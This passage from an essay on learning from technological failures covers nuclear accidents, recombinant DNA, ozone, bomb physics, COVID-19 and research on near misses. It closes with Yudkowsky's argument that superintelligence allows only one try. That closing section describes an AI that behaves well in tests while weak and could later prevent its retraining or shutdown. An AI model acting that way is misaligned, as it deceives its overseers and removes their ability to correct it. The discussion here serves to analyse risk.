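When the cost threshold rises tenfold, the share of nuclear events above it falls only to about 28 per cent of what it was. About 28 per cent of the events cost more than $200 million, 8 per cent more than $2 billion, and 0.7 per cent more than Fukushima's $166 billion. At one event a year, an accident at least as costly as Fukushima has a 50 per cent chance of happening within about a century. Wheatley and colleagues give a range of 60 to 150 years, assuming that 388 reactors keep running and that reforms since Fukushima make no difference.

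With an exponent this small, the average cost of an accident is infinite unless accident costs have an upper limit. If the worst possible accident would cost about as much as Fukushima, the expected loss is around $1.5 billion a year. If it would cost ten times as much, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year. We cannot tell from the accident record which figure is closer, and Häfele thought experience would stop being a guide for accidents this extreme.

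Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms may have made extreme accidents more prominent, since better control of a complex system can suppress small failures but lead to larger ones. The evidence for this is thin. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that American reforms had hardly touched, and a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. The apparent drop in median cost may also be partly due to reporting, because operators probably reported more small events after 1979. The fall in frequency is much better supported than the change in severity.

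A simpler explanation is that the industry learned more about failures it had seen often than about rare ones that began outside the plant. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, studied accidents together with their precursors and attribute 95 per cent of the risk to external factors. They calculate that new designs aimed at these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one in 300 years. In 2008, engineers working for Fukushima's owner estimated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far higher than the plant's defences, but the company did not act on the estimate in time. The danger could therefore be anticipated, but the warning failed for much the same reason as Croker's warnings about factories.

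A quiet period does not mean that the problem has gone away. *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events* (2026) finds that the intervals between nuclear events follow an exponential distribution, as they would if events occurred at random and at a constant rate. Under that pattern, ten years without an accident do not change the chance of one tomorrow.

Society has survived every nuclear accident so far, and the large ones were highly visible. But disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima came 25 years apart, and a reactor can run for longer than that, so operators may commit to a design decades before its worst weakness appears.

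### Recombinant DNA

Biologists took precautions with recombinant DNA before anyone had been hurt. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better.

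About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so any that escaped from a broken flask would probably die whatever genes they carried. The guidelines banned a few experiments outright.

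Scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself. Other specialists reviewed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* and judged it very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. The government began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed only modest precautions. From 1982, American patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

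This process worked without a disaster. Biologists learned from trials, as Wildavsky said people must, but any failure in those trials would have stayed small. The delay was also short, since the voluntary pause lasted less than a year for most work and the strictest rules lasted only a few years more.

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it because he thought the alarm had wasted time and money. He may have been right about the experiments of the 1970s, which may never have been dangerous. But researchers could not have known that in 1974, and they learned that the danger was small partly from work done under containment.

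The reassuring results also covered only accidents with a weakened gut bacterium, not deliberate misuse. The Asilomar meeting had left biological weapons off its agenda, and in the same decade the Soviet Union began a secret programme to make weapons with the new methods. The safety of *E. coli* did not predict the mousepox accident in Australia about 25 years later. Citing recombinant DNA as proof that early fears about a technology are usually exaggerated therefore stretches the lesson well beyond the organisms that scientists tested.

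### The ozone layer

The ozone case took much longer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground and so drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light releases their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps, but manufacturers kept selling the gases for refrigerators, foams and solvents.

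As scientists refined their models, the danger seemed to shrink. In 1979 the US National Research Council expected continued use of CFCs to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1984 it expected only 2 to 4 per cent.

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Nobody had predicted this seasonal loss, now called the ozone hole, because the early models left out chemical reactions on the icy clouds of the polar winter. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made substances as its primary cause.

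Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after scientists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and a little over two years after the discovery of the ozone hole was announced. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. That month, scientists were still using aircraft flights into the hole to gather the evidence that tied it to chlorine. After they had that evidence, governments strengthened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs altogether.

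The treaty depended on both foresight and visible damage. Without the 1974 theory, scientists would have had no obvious explanation for the ozone hole in 1985 and would probably have spent years looking for one. Negotiations had also begun before the discovery, and in March 1985 governments had signed a framework convention that contained no limits on CFCs. But foresight had produced only partial bans in a few countries, and official estimates of the danger were falling. Governments would probably not have agreed to a complete phase-out so soon if the hole had not appeared.

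People were also fortunate that the severe ozone loss occurred over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives, and that the loss elsewhere was much milder. British scientists had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it. Without those measurements, or if the most severe loss had started over populated regions, people would have learned the same lesson after more harm.

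The ozone layer recovers slowly even after the correction. One of the main CFCs lasts about a century in the air on average, so about 60 per cent of a release is still there fifty years later. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a 2022 international assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

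Researchers have since become less optimistic about the Antarctic ozone hole. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a Pulse of NH article on a report by NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air. The previous year's hole was one of the smallest since 1992. A senior member of NASA's ozone team said the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000. The next full international assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

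Part of the delay comes from a mistake in the treaty. Negotiators left out CFCs and similar gases used as raw materials for other chemicals because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, identify these emissions as a cause of delay. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the delay at up to ten years and also lists space debris as a cause. Scientists found this out only because they kept monitoring the atmosphere after governments thought they had solved the problem, and governments can still correct the mistake.

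The Montreal Protocol is often presented as a model for controlling other technologies, but it had advantages that many of them lack. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were feasible. A country also lost little by giving up the gases before others did.

### Two thermonuclear calculations

Physicists could not safely test whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this practically impossible. The full written analysis, by Teller and two others, is dated August 1946, a year after the first three nuclear explosions, so the physicists who detonated those bombs relied on earlier, less complete work.

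The 1946 report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate they thought was far too high, and the losses were still larger. Even so, they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support.

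In the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The yield was two and a half times what the designers had estimated, because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter one, lithium-6, to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, which fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, was inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split it too, producing extra tritium and releasing more neutrons.

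Fallout from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 covered inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The explosion was much larger than predicted because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would add little to the yield. They quickly understood their mistake, and it helped them build weapons, because natural lithium is mostly lithium-7 and much cheaper than the enriched kind. Later in March they tested a bomb fuelled with natural lithium, which yielded 11 megatons. The public drew a different lesson, and the outcry over fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

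The physicists who correctly ruled out ignition of the atmosphere in 1946 only had to show that a bomb would stay below a threshold, so they could make every doubtful assumption as unfavourable as possible and see whether the answer changed. The Bravo team had to predict the bomb's yield, and its estimate was too low because it left out a reaction involving lithium-7. This suggests that people can sometimes trust a prediction about an untested danger if it holds under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But the method cannot protect against a process that nobody has thought of, and the Bravo team missed one despite having capable physicists and a large budget.

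Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in a 2010 paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. The chance of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 per cent if the argument is flawed. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated risk. Once the calculated risk is that small, improving the calculation achieves almost nothing. It is more useful to have independent teams look for flaws, or to find another argument that does not share the first one's assumptions.

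The ignition question meets none of the five conditions, so people could only anticipate the answer. They got it right, which shows that anticipation can work for a danger that allows no second trial. It helped that the question was narrow and depended on well-studied physics.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a recent test of whether humanity learns from a disaster that reaches almost everyone, although it was not a technology, whatever its origin. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Nearly every government had reason to prepare better for the next pandemic.

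Some countries had already learned from a smaller outbreak. In 2015 another coronavirus disease, MERS, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government had been slow to test for it, and afterwards changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020 South Korea was testing thousands of people a day for COVID-19 while many richer countries still could not. Those countries had not had a comparable outbreak of their own, and most failed to learn from South Korea's.

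People also learned a lot during the COVID-19 pandemic. Regulators authorised vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, much faster than for any previous vaccine. Decades of earlier research contributed as much to this achievement as the emergency did.

International rules have changed more slowly. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it cannot bind any country until countries ratify it, and they cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the proposed system, laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026).

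Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. Talks in September ended without consensus, although Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegations saw their positions converging. In October, members of the United Nations approved a political declaration urging negotiators to finish. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Meanwhile, the United States has left WHO. It dates its withdrawal to 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a partisan outlet critical of the agreement.

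The dispute is mainly about who should pay for the remedy, not what went wrong. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought most of the early vaccines, and they want a guaranteed share in return for the samples they provide. Countries with large drug companies are reluctant to promise one. The two sides could agree on every fact about 2020 and still have this dispute, much as New York's employers and reformers did after the Triangle fire.

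Governments can also fail to act on a lesson during the disaster itself. Gazeta News reports that Brazil lacked testing supplies at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and that President Jair Bolsonaro undermined public health advice by denying the danger. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised the promotion of unproven treatments.

Some lessons cannot yet be learned because the cause of the failure is unknown. Most of the published evidence on COVID-19 favours an animal origin, but a laboratory accident has not been ruled out. An animal origin would call for precautions on wildlife markets, and a laboratory accident would call for precautions on research. Governments could tighten both, but they are under little pressure to do so while people still argue about the cause.

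Independent scores of pandemic preparedness are hard to interpret. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries on their capacity to deal with outbreaks, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered very high death tolls. Better laboratories and laws presumably help, but the index, which is based largely on such things, did not predict how well governments would use them. The average score in its 2021 edition was only 38.9 out of 100, barely changed from before the pandemic. The world has better vaccine technology and more experience than in 2019, but cooperation between governments is in some ways weaker. Whether the world is better prepared overall is uncertain, and may remain so until the next pandemic.

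### The limits of case histories

The six cases could not have included a technology that ended in ruin for everyone, because no one would have survived to record it. This problem is related to the anthropic shadow. Even without it, six cases would be a very small sample. Suppose someone picked six dangerous technologies at random from a list that included any ruinous ones, and none of the six had ended in ruin. The true share of ruinous technologies could still be as high as 39 per cent, because the chance of drawing six safe ones would then be (1 − 0.39)⁶, or about 5 per cent. A hundred safe draws would lower that upper limit to about 3 per cent.

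Writers choose case histories knowing how they turned out. They use aviation to show that people learn from accidents, and the ozone layer to show that treaties work. In the summer of 1954, with the Comets grounded, a writer might have used aviation to show that people don't learn from accidents. Writers overlook other technologies because people gave them up. Passenger airships might have become safe with another fifty years of trials, but hardly anyone wanted to fly in them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

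Knowing the outcome also makes the right lesson look more obvious than it was. The Davis-Besse valve clearly mattered in hindsight, but operators report many faults, most of which lead to nothing, and the one that foreshadows a disaster does not necessarily stand out beforehand. French nuclear operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, according to Wheatley and colleagues.

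Predictions written down before the outcome avoid some of this hindsight, and their record is mixed. Experts have sometimes overestimated new dangers and sometimes underestimated them. The 1946 physicists were right. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, although nobody foresaw the form it first took. The worst fears about recombinant DNA have not come true, and the Bravo designers expected a far smaller explosion than they got. Engineers' estimates of reactor accidents have generally been too low, according to studies that Wheatley and colleagues cite.

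## Evidence from studies of how organisations and people learn from failure

Case histories tend to cover famous failures. Statistical studies can include every launch or flight in an industry and test whether organisations do better after failing.

### Rockets, and a problem with the method

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai counted each orbital launch organisation's earlier successes and failures and estimated how the two counts affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Past failures reduced that chance more than past successes did, and their benefit wore off more slowly. How much an organisation learned also depended on the size of the failure and on how much experience it already had. Space launches are a favourable case because, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points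 out, launch failures are hard to conceal.

Part of this result may come from the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the rocket study among several that use a similar approach, and shows that this approach can produce apparent learning from random numbers. Its example is an imaginary organisation that makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes.

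Suppose we divide this history into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises, and the only failure comes at the end, when the number of past successes is highest. A regression that includes both counts will therefore tend to make successes appear to lead to failure and failures appear to improve later performance. This effect was statistically significant in most of the simulated histories, even though the simulations involved no learning.

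The paper then examines American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. The usual method again shows apparent learning, but only about half as much as in random data built to resemble the transplants. A corrected method, which uses the most recent operations instead of the whole history, shows no sign of learning. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day (about 1.9 per cent, compared with the usual 1.2 per cent), though the estimate is very uncertain.

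This does not refute Madsen and Desai, whose analysis differs in ways that may reduce the problem. Transplants may also be harder to learn from than rocket launches, because some very sick patients will die however well the surgeons work, whereas an exploding rocket nearly always has a fault that engineers can look for. Still, the claim that organisations learn more from failure than from success is less secure than it looks.

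### Which airline accidents taught most

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked a narrower question, which was whether airlines learn more from accidents with varied causes or from accidents with similar ones. They studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety with the index

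−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the causes that fall in category *i*. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores about 0.64. An accident with one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores about 1.10.

Airlines whose recent failures had varied causes went on to have fewer failures. The average rate was about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within single events was associated with about 0.9 fewer per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer. The number of past failures seemed to matter much less, since a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with only about 0.2 fewer. But airlines with many failures also tended to have varied ones (the correlation was 0.82), so the two effects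 are difficult to separate.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how varied failures might help an airline learn. In one accident, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. After either accident alone, the airline could have just blamed the people involved, but looking at the two together, it noticed that everyone was rushing because the company prized on-time departures. The statistics were consistent with this example, as airlines with varied past failures later had fewer pilot errors. Repeated failures from the same cause did not make that cause rarer, except in accidents that had only one cause.

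Variety did not seem to help the dozen largest carriers, which improved as the whole industry gained experience. They may have been learning from other airlines, or benefiting from better aircraft and stricter regulation, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies its warning to this study as well. But Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years, which is closer to the corrected method, and their main finding is about the variety of failures rather than the number, so their result is probably the more reliable of the two. Neither study could assign accidents at random. An airline that has just had an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next by chance alone, and inspectors may also be watching it more closely.

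### How long lessons last

Haunschild and Sullivan also tried several ways of giving older accidents less weight. The version that fitted the data best gave full weight to accidents in the previous year, two thirds to those in the year before, one third to those in the year before that, and none to older ones. The differences between versions were small, so this is only a hint that an airline's own lessons fade within a few years. A lesson that regulators have written into the rules can last much longer, but it would show up in these figures as an industry-wide improvement.

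NASA forgot a lesson from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986 after a seal failed in one of its boosters. Hot gas had damaged similar seals on earlier flights. *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 because insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and since those shuttles had all landed safely, managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance matter.

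Within months of the *Columbia* disaster in 2003, a commission had gone through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The commission concluded that NASA had never properly corrected the organisational faults behind the *Challenger* disaster seventeen years earlier.

### Why near misses can make people bolder

NASA managers had treated their near misses as successes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether other people do the same. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

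Dillon and Tinsley then gave people information about a risky mission and asked them to choose what to do. In one experiment, some participants also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and they chose the riskier course more often than those who had not read it. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. So giving managers an accurate estimate of the odds may not be enough to make them careful.

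Surviving a near miss is some evidence of safety, so becoming calmer afterwards is sometimes reasonable. The mistake is to record the survival and ignore the near miss, which is evidence of danger. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be well or badly designed. Each year, a well-designed plant has a 2 per cent chance of a near miss and a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster, while a badly designed plant has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster. A manager who notes only that the year passed without a disaster should put the probability of a bad design at about 49 per cent, but one who also notes that the year included a near miss should put it at about 91 per cent.

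*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that how people interpret a near miss can affect how much risk they take afterwards. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen took more risks, whereas people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The scenarios studied included hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

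Experimenters can randomly choose who hears about a near miss, so these results are good evidence that near misses change people's choices. But the participants mostly made decisions on paper or for small payoffs, and nobody could have been hurt.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used American records from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

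According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learn from a near miss only if it belongs to a category that they already recognise and know has caused accidents. Madsen made the same point in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), saying that airlines paid more attention to the risks behind past accidents than to those that might cause future ones. This seriously limits the use of near misses as warnings of new dangers, even in an industry that Madsen thinks pays more attention to them than any other.

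Airlines can miss the danger in a risky landing that ends safely. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 came in to Burbank, California, steeply and too fast, ran off the end of a short runway, went through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station. Similar landings had ended safely before. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway, so at another airport the airline might have counted the same approach as another success.

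Some near misses are also ambiguous. Georgetown University describes a month of tracking data from four American airports, during which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times without colliding. Atlanta had the most events, with 21, but it also had by far the most traffic. Memphis had five, but its rate was more than three times Atlanta's. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a high figure means that an airport is heading for a collision or that its staff are skilled at moving aircraft close together, which the counts alone cannot show.

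### Why experience makes rare dangers look smaller

People can at least notice near misses, but experience usually gives them no sign of a rare danger. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) reports an experiment on this with 100 students. Half of them read the odds of two gambles before choosing between them. The other half saw no odds and had to learn by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked on a computer before choosing.

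In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who sampled outcomes instead. Those who sampled behaved as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

Small samples explain much of this result, since the students typically drew only about 15 samples per problem. If people sample a 1 per cent event 20 times, about 82 per cent of them (0.99²⁰) will never see it and, if they trust their experience, will estimate its probability as zero. The other 18 per cent will see it at least once and, if they trust their experience, will think it at least five times as common as it is. The average of all these estimates is still correct.

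| Number of trials | Never see a 1-in-100 event | Never see a 1-in-1,000 event | Never see a 1-in-10,000 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 2,000 | almost 0% | 14% | 82% |

A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It confirmed that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by sampling, and found that small samples were the largest cause. Some of the difference remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as the odds predicted, so psychology also plays a part.

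People who read the odds often make the opposite mistake and give rare events too much weight. This matters for the dispute between Wildavsky and Bostrom. A society that relies on experience, as Wildavsky recommends, will usually underrate a rare disaster until it happens, but one that relies on experts' descriptions may overrate some disasters.

Organisations can reduce the problem by pooling their records. A hundred similar plants that each run for 20 years have 2,000 years of experience between them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of an accident every year, about 82 of the plants will never have one, and their managers may well think the danger exaggerated. Together, though, the plants can expect about 20 accidents, enough for a reasonable estimate of the risk. Even pooled records can miss rarer accidents. If each plant's chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, the whole group has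 an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 years, the same chance that a single plant has when the risk is 1 per cent a year.

The laboratory researchers had programmed the rare outcome and knew its probability, and the airline records contained real crashes. In neither kind of study were people learning about an event that had never happened, and pooling more records would not produce a record of one. For such dangers, people need a theory, as chemists had for CFCs.

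### Learning from one's own failures

People can also fail to learn from obvious failures. In *Not Learning From Failure—the Greatest Failure of All* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach report five studies with 1,674 participants in total. People answered questions with two possible answers, such as what a symbol in an unfamiliar script meant, and then heard whether they were right. Either response was enough to identify the correct answer. Yet on a later test, people had learned less from being wrong than from being right, even when they could earn money by learning.

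Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-esteem. Participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which supports this explanation. Nina Keith and colleagues replicated the basic effect in 2022, but found that it weakened when the feedback spelled out the correct answer or when the experimenters presented the stakes as a loss.

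A study of heart surgeons by Staats and Gino (2013) fits this pattern. The surgeons' results improved with their own past successes and got worse with their own past failures, the opposite of what Madsen and Desai found for rocket organisations. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists this study among those that used the doubtful method. But that method tends to make failures look helpful, so it cannot easily explain a result in which they look harmful.

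Quiz questions are very different from reactor accidents, and a wrong answer is easier to ignore than a destroyed rocket. Who does the learning may explain the difference between people and organisations. After a rocket explodes, engineers who did not make the mistake can study it. Aviation's separate accident investigators have the same advantage, since they are learning from someone else's failure.

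### What institutions can improve

Institutions can probably do more about visibility than about any of the other four conditions. Much of what goes wrong never reaches anyone who could learn from it. In a survey of 349 hospital nurses, reported in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only a third correctly recognised a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. *Fix and forget or fix and report* describes health workers who nearly always solved the immediate problem and moved on. It cites an earlier study in which hospital staff lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to faults that somebody could have removed. Near misses also rarely appear in databases of patients' outcomes, because they cause no lasting harm, as *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* notes.

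Fear of blame is one reason people don't report failures. Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, has asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserve blame, and they usually say 2 to 5 per cent. When she asks what share people treat as blameworthy, they say 70 to 90 per cent. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but a gap that wide gives employees good reason to keep quiet. Confidential reporting, as in American aviation, removes some of the fear.

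Leaders can also make near misses easier to recognise. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. When NASA's leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project, staff were more likely to recognise near misses instead of counting them as successes. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* cites research suggesting that when managers are committed to safety, workers can report more incidents while fewer actually occur. Judging safety by the number of reports could therefore be misleading, and punishing a high number will discourage workers from reporting.

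Institutions can also help people apply lessons to new situations by comparing failures that look unrelated and by training people to deal with the unexpected. In 2008, Nina Keith and Michael Frese pooled 24 studies of training that encourages people to make mistakes and explore them. These trainees later outperformed others by about 0.44 standard deviations, and the advantage was larger on tasks that differed from those they had practised. The tasks were modest, such as learning to use software, so the results are encouraging for flexible skills but provide little evidence about disasters.

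Pooled records help people learn sooner, since everyone can learn from the first accident, wherever it happens. Permanent rules help correct problems, as New York's factory commission argued in 1912. Institutions have less control over how quickly a harm appears, or how expensive it is to change a technology that millions of people already use.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that as airlines get better at preventing accidents and serious incidents, they have fewer of them to learn from. It therefore urges airlines to study ordinary flights too, including how crews cope when small things go wrong. This may reveal a weakness before it causes an accident, but only if somebody recognises it, and airlines have found it hard to recognise weaknesses in their less obvious near misses.

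Whether a harm is survivable depends on how large a trial is and how far its effects can spread, not on any of these measures. People have to settle the trial's size and possible spread before it begins.

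## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones

AI developers already learn by trial and error. They test a model, release it, correct some of the faults that appear and then build a stronger one, often within a year. For the strongest systems, this method works only if the lessons from weaker ones still apply. A system that could overpower humanity may fail for the same reasons as a chatbot that gives bad advice, or for entirely different ones, and researchers disagree sharply about how much they can learn about such a system from weaker ones.

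### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he explains what he means by saying that humanity gets only one try at it, using examples mostly from outside AI.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Nobody could repair it in person, but the engineers had expected problems and had built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

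The radio link let the Viking engineers correct many kinds of mistake, but not one that broke the link. AI developers similarly hope to correct a misbehaving system by retraining it or switching it off, and they would be just as helpless if the system could prevent both. NASA had designed the lander to last about 90 days on the surface, and it had worked for much longer than that when contact was lost. A way of making repairs can be very valuable even if it eventually fails, provided that the failure does as little harm as the loss of an old lander.

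The Maginot Line shows how experience can mislead. In 1929 France began building a very expensive chain of forts, which Yudkowsky thinks would easily have held in the First World War. French commanders defended the forested Ardennes more lightly because they expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give their own troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans crossed quickly under the protection of their aircraft, and France fell within six weeks.

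Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who argues that France has more than one try because it will fight many battles and can lose some of them. The official wrongly assumes that if a project can recover from failures in its parts, it can also recover from failure as a whole. A shoe start-up, for example, can redesign its shoes many times but usually can't recover from running out of money.

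Other countries survived France's defeat and learned from it, so it was not ruin in the strictest sense. The United States Army set up its Armored Force within weeks of the French surrender, and the Allies liberated France four years later. If a superintelligence defeated humanity, no allies would be left to learn from the defeat or reverse it.

### Why safe tests may mislead

Yudkowsky argues that developers may not learn enough from early failures, because they can only experiment on AI systems that are too weak to kill everyone, and then have to apply the results to systems that are strong enough to do so. He does not claim that early failures teach nothing. NASA learned from its earlier probes, and France learned from the previous war.

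Tests under artificial conditions can be unreliable even for simple machines. In 1993 NASA lost its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight. Engineers understood the physics very well and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on the ground. Researchers understand how AI models work internally far less well than NASA understood fuel and valves.

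Unlike a space probe, an AI system can have a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. If it reasons well but cannot overpower people, it will work out that trying to would fail. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which a clever thief would give back.

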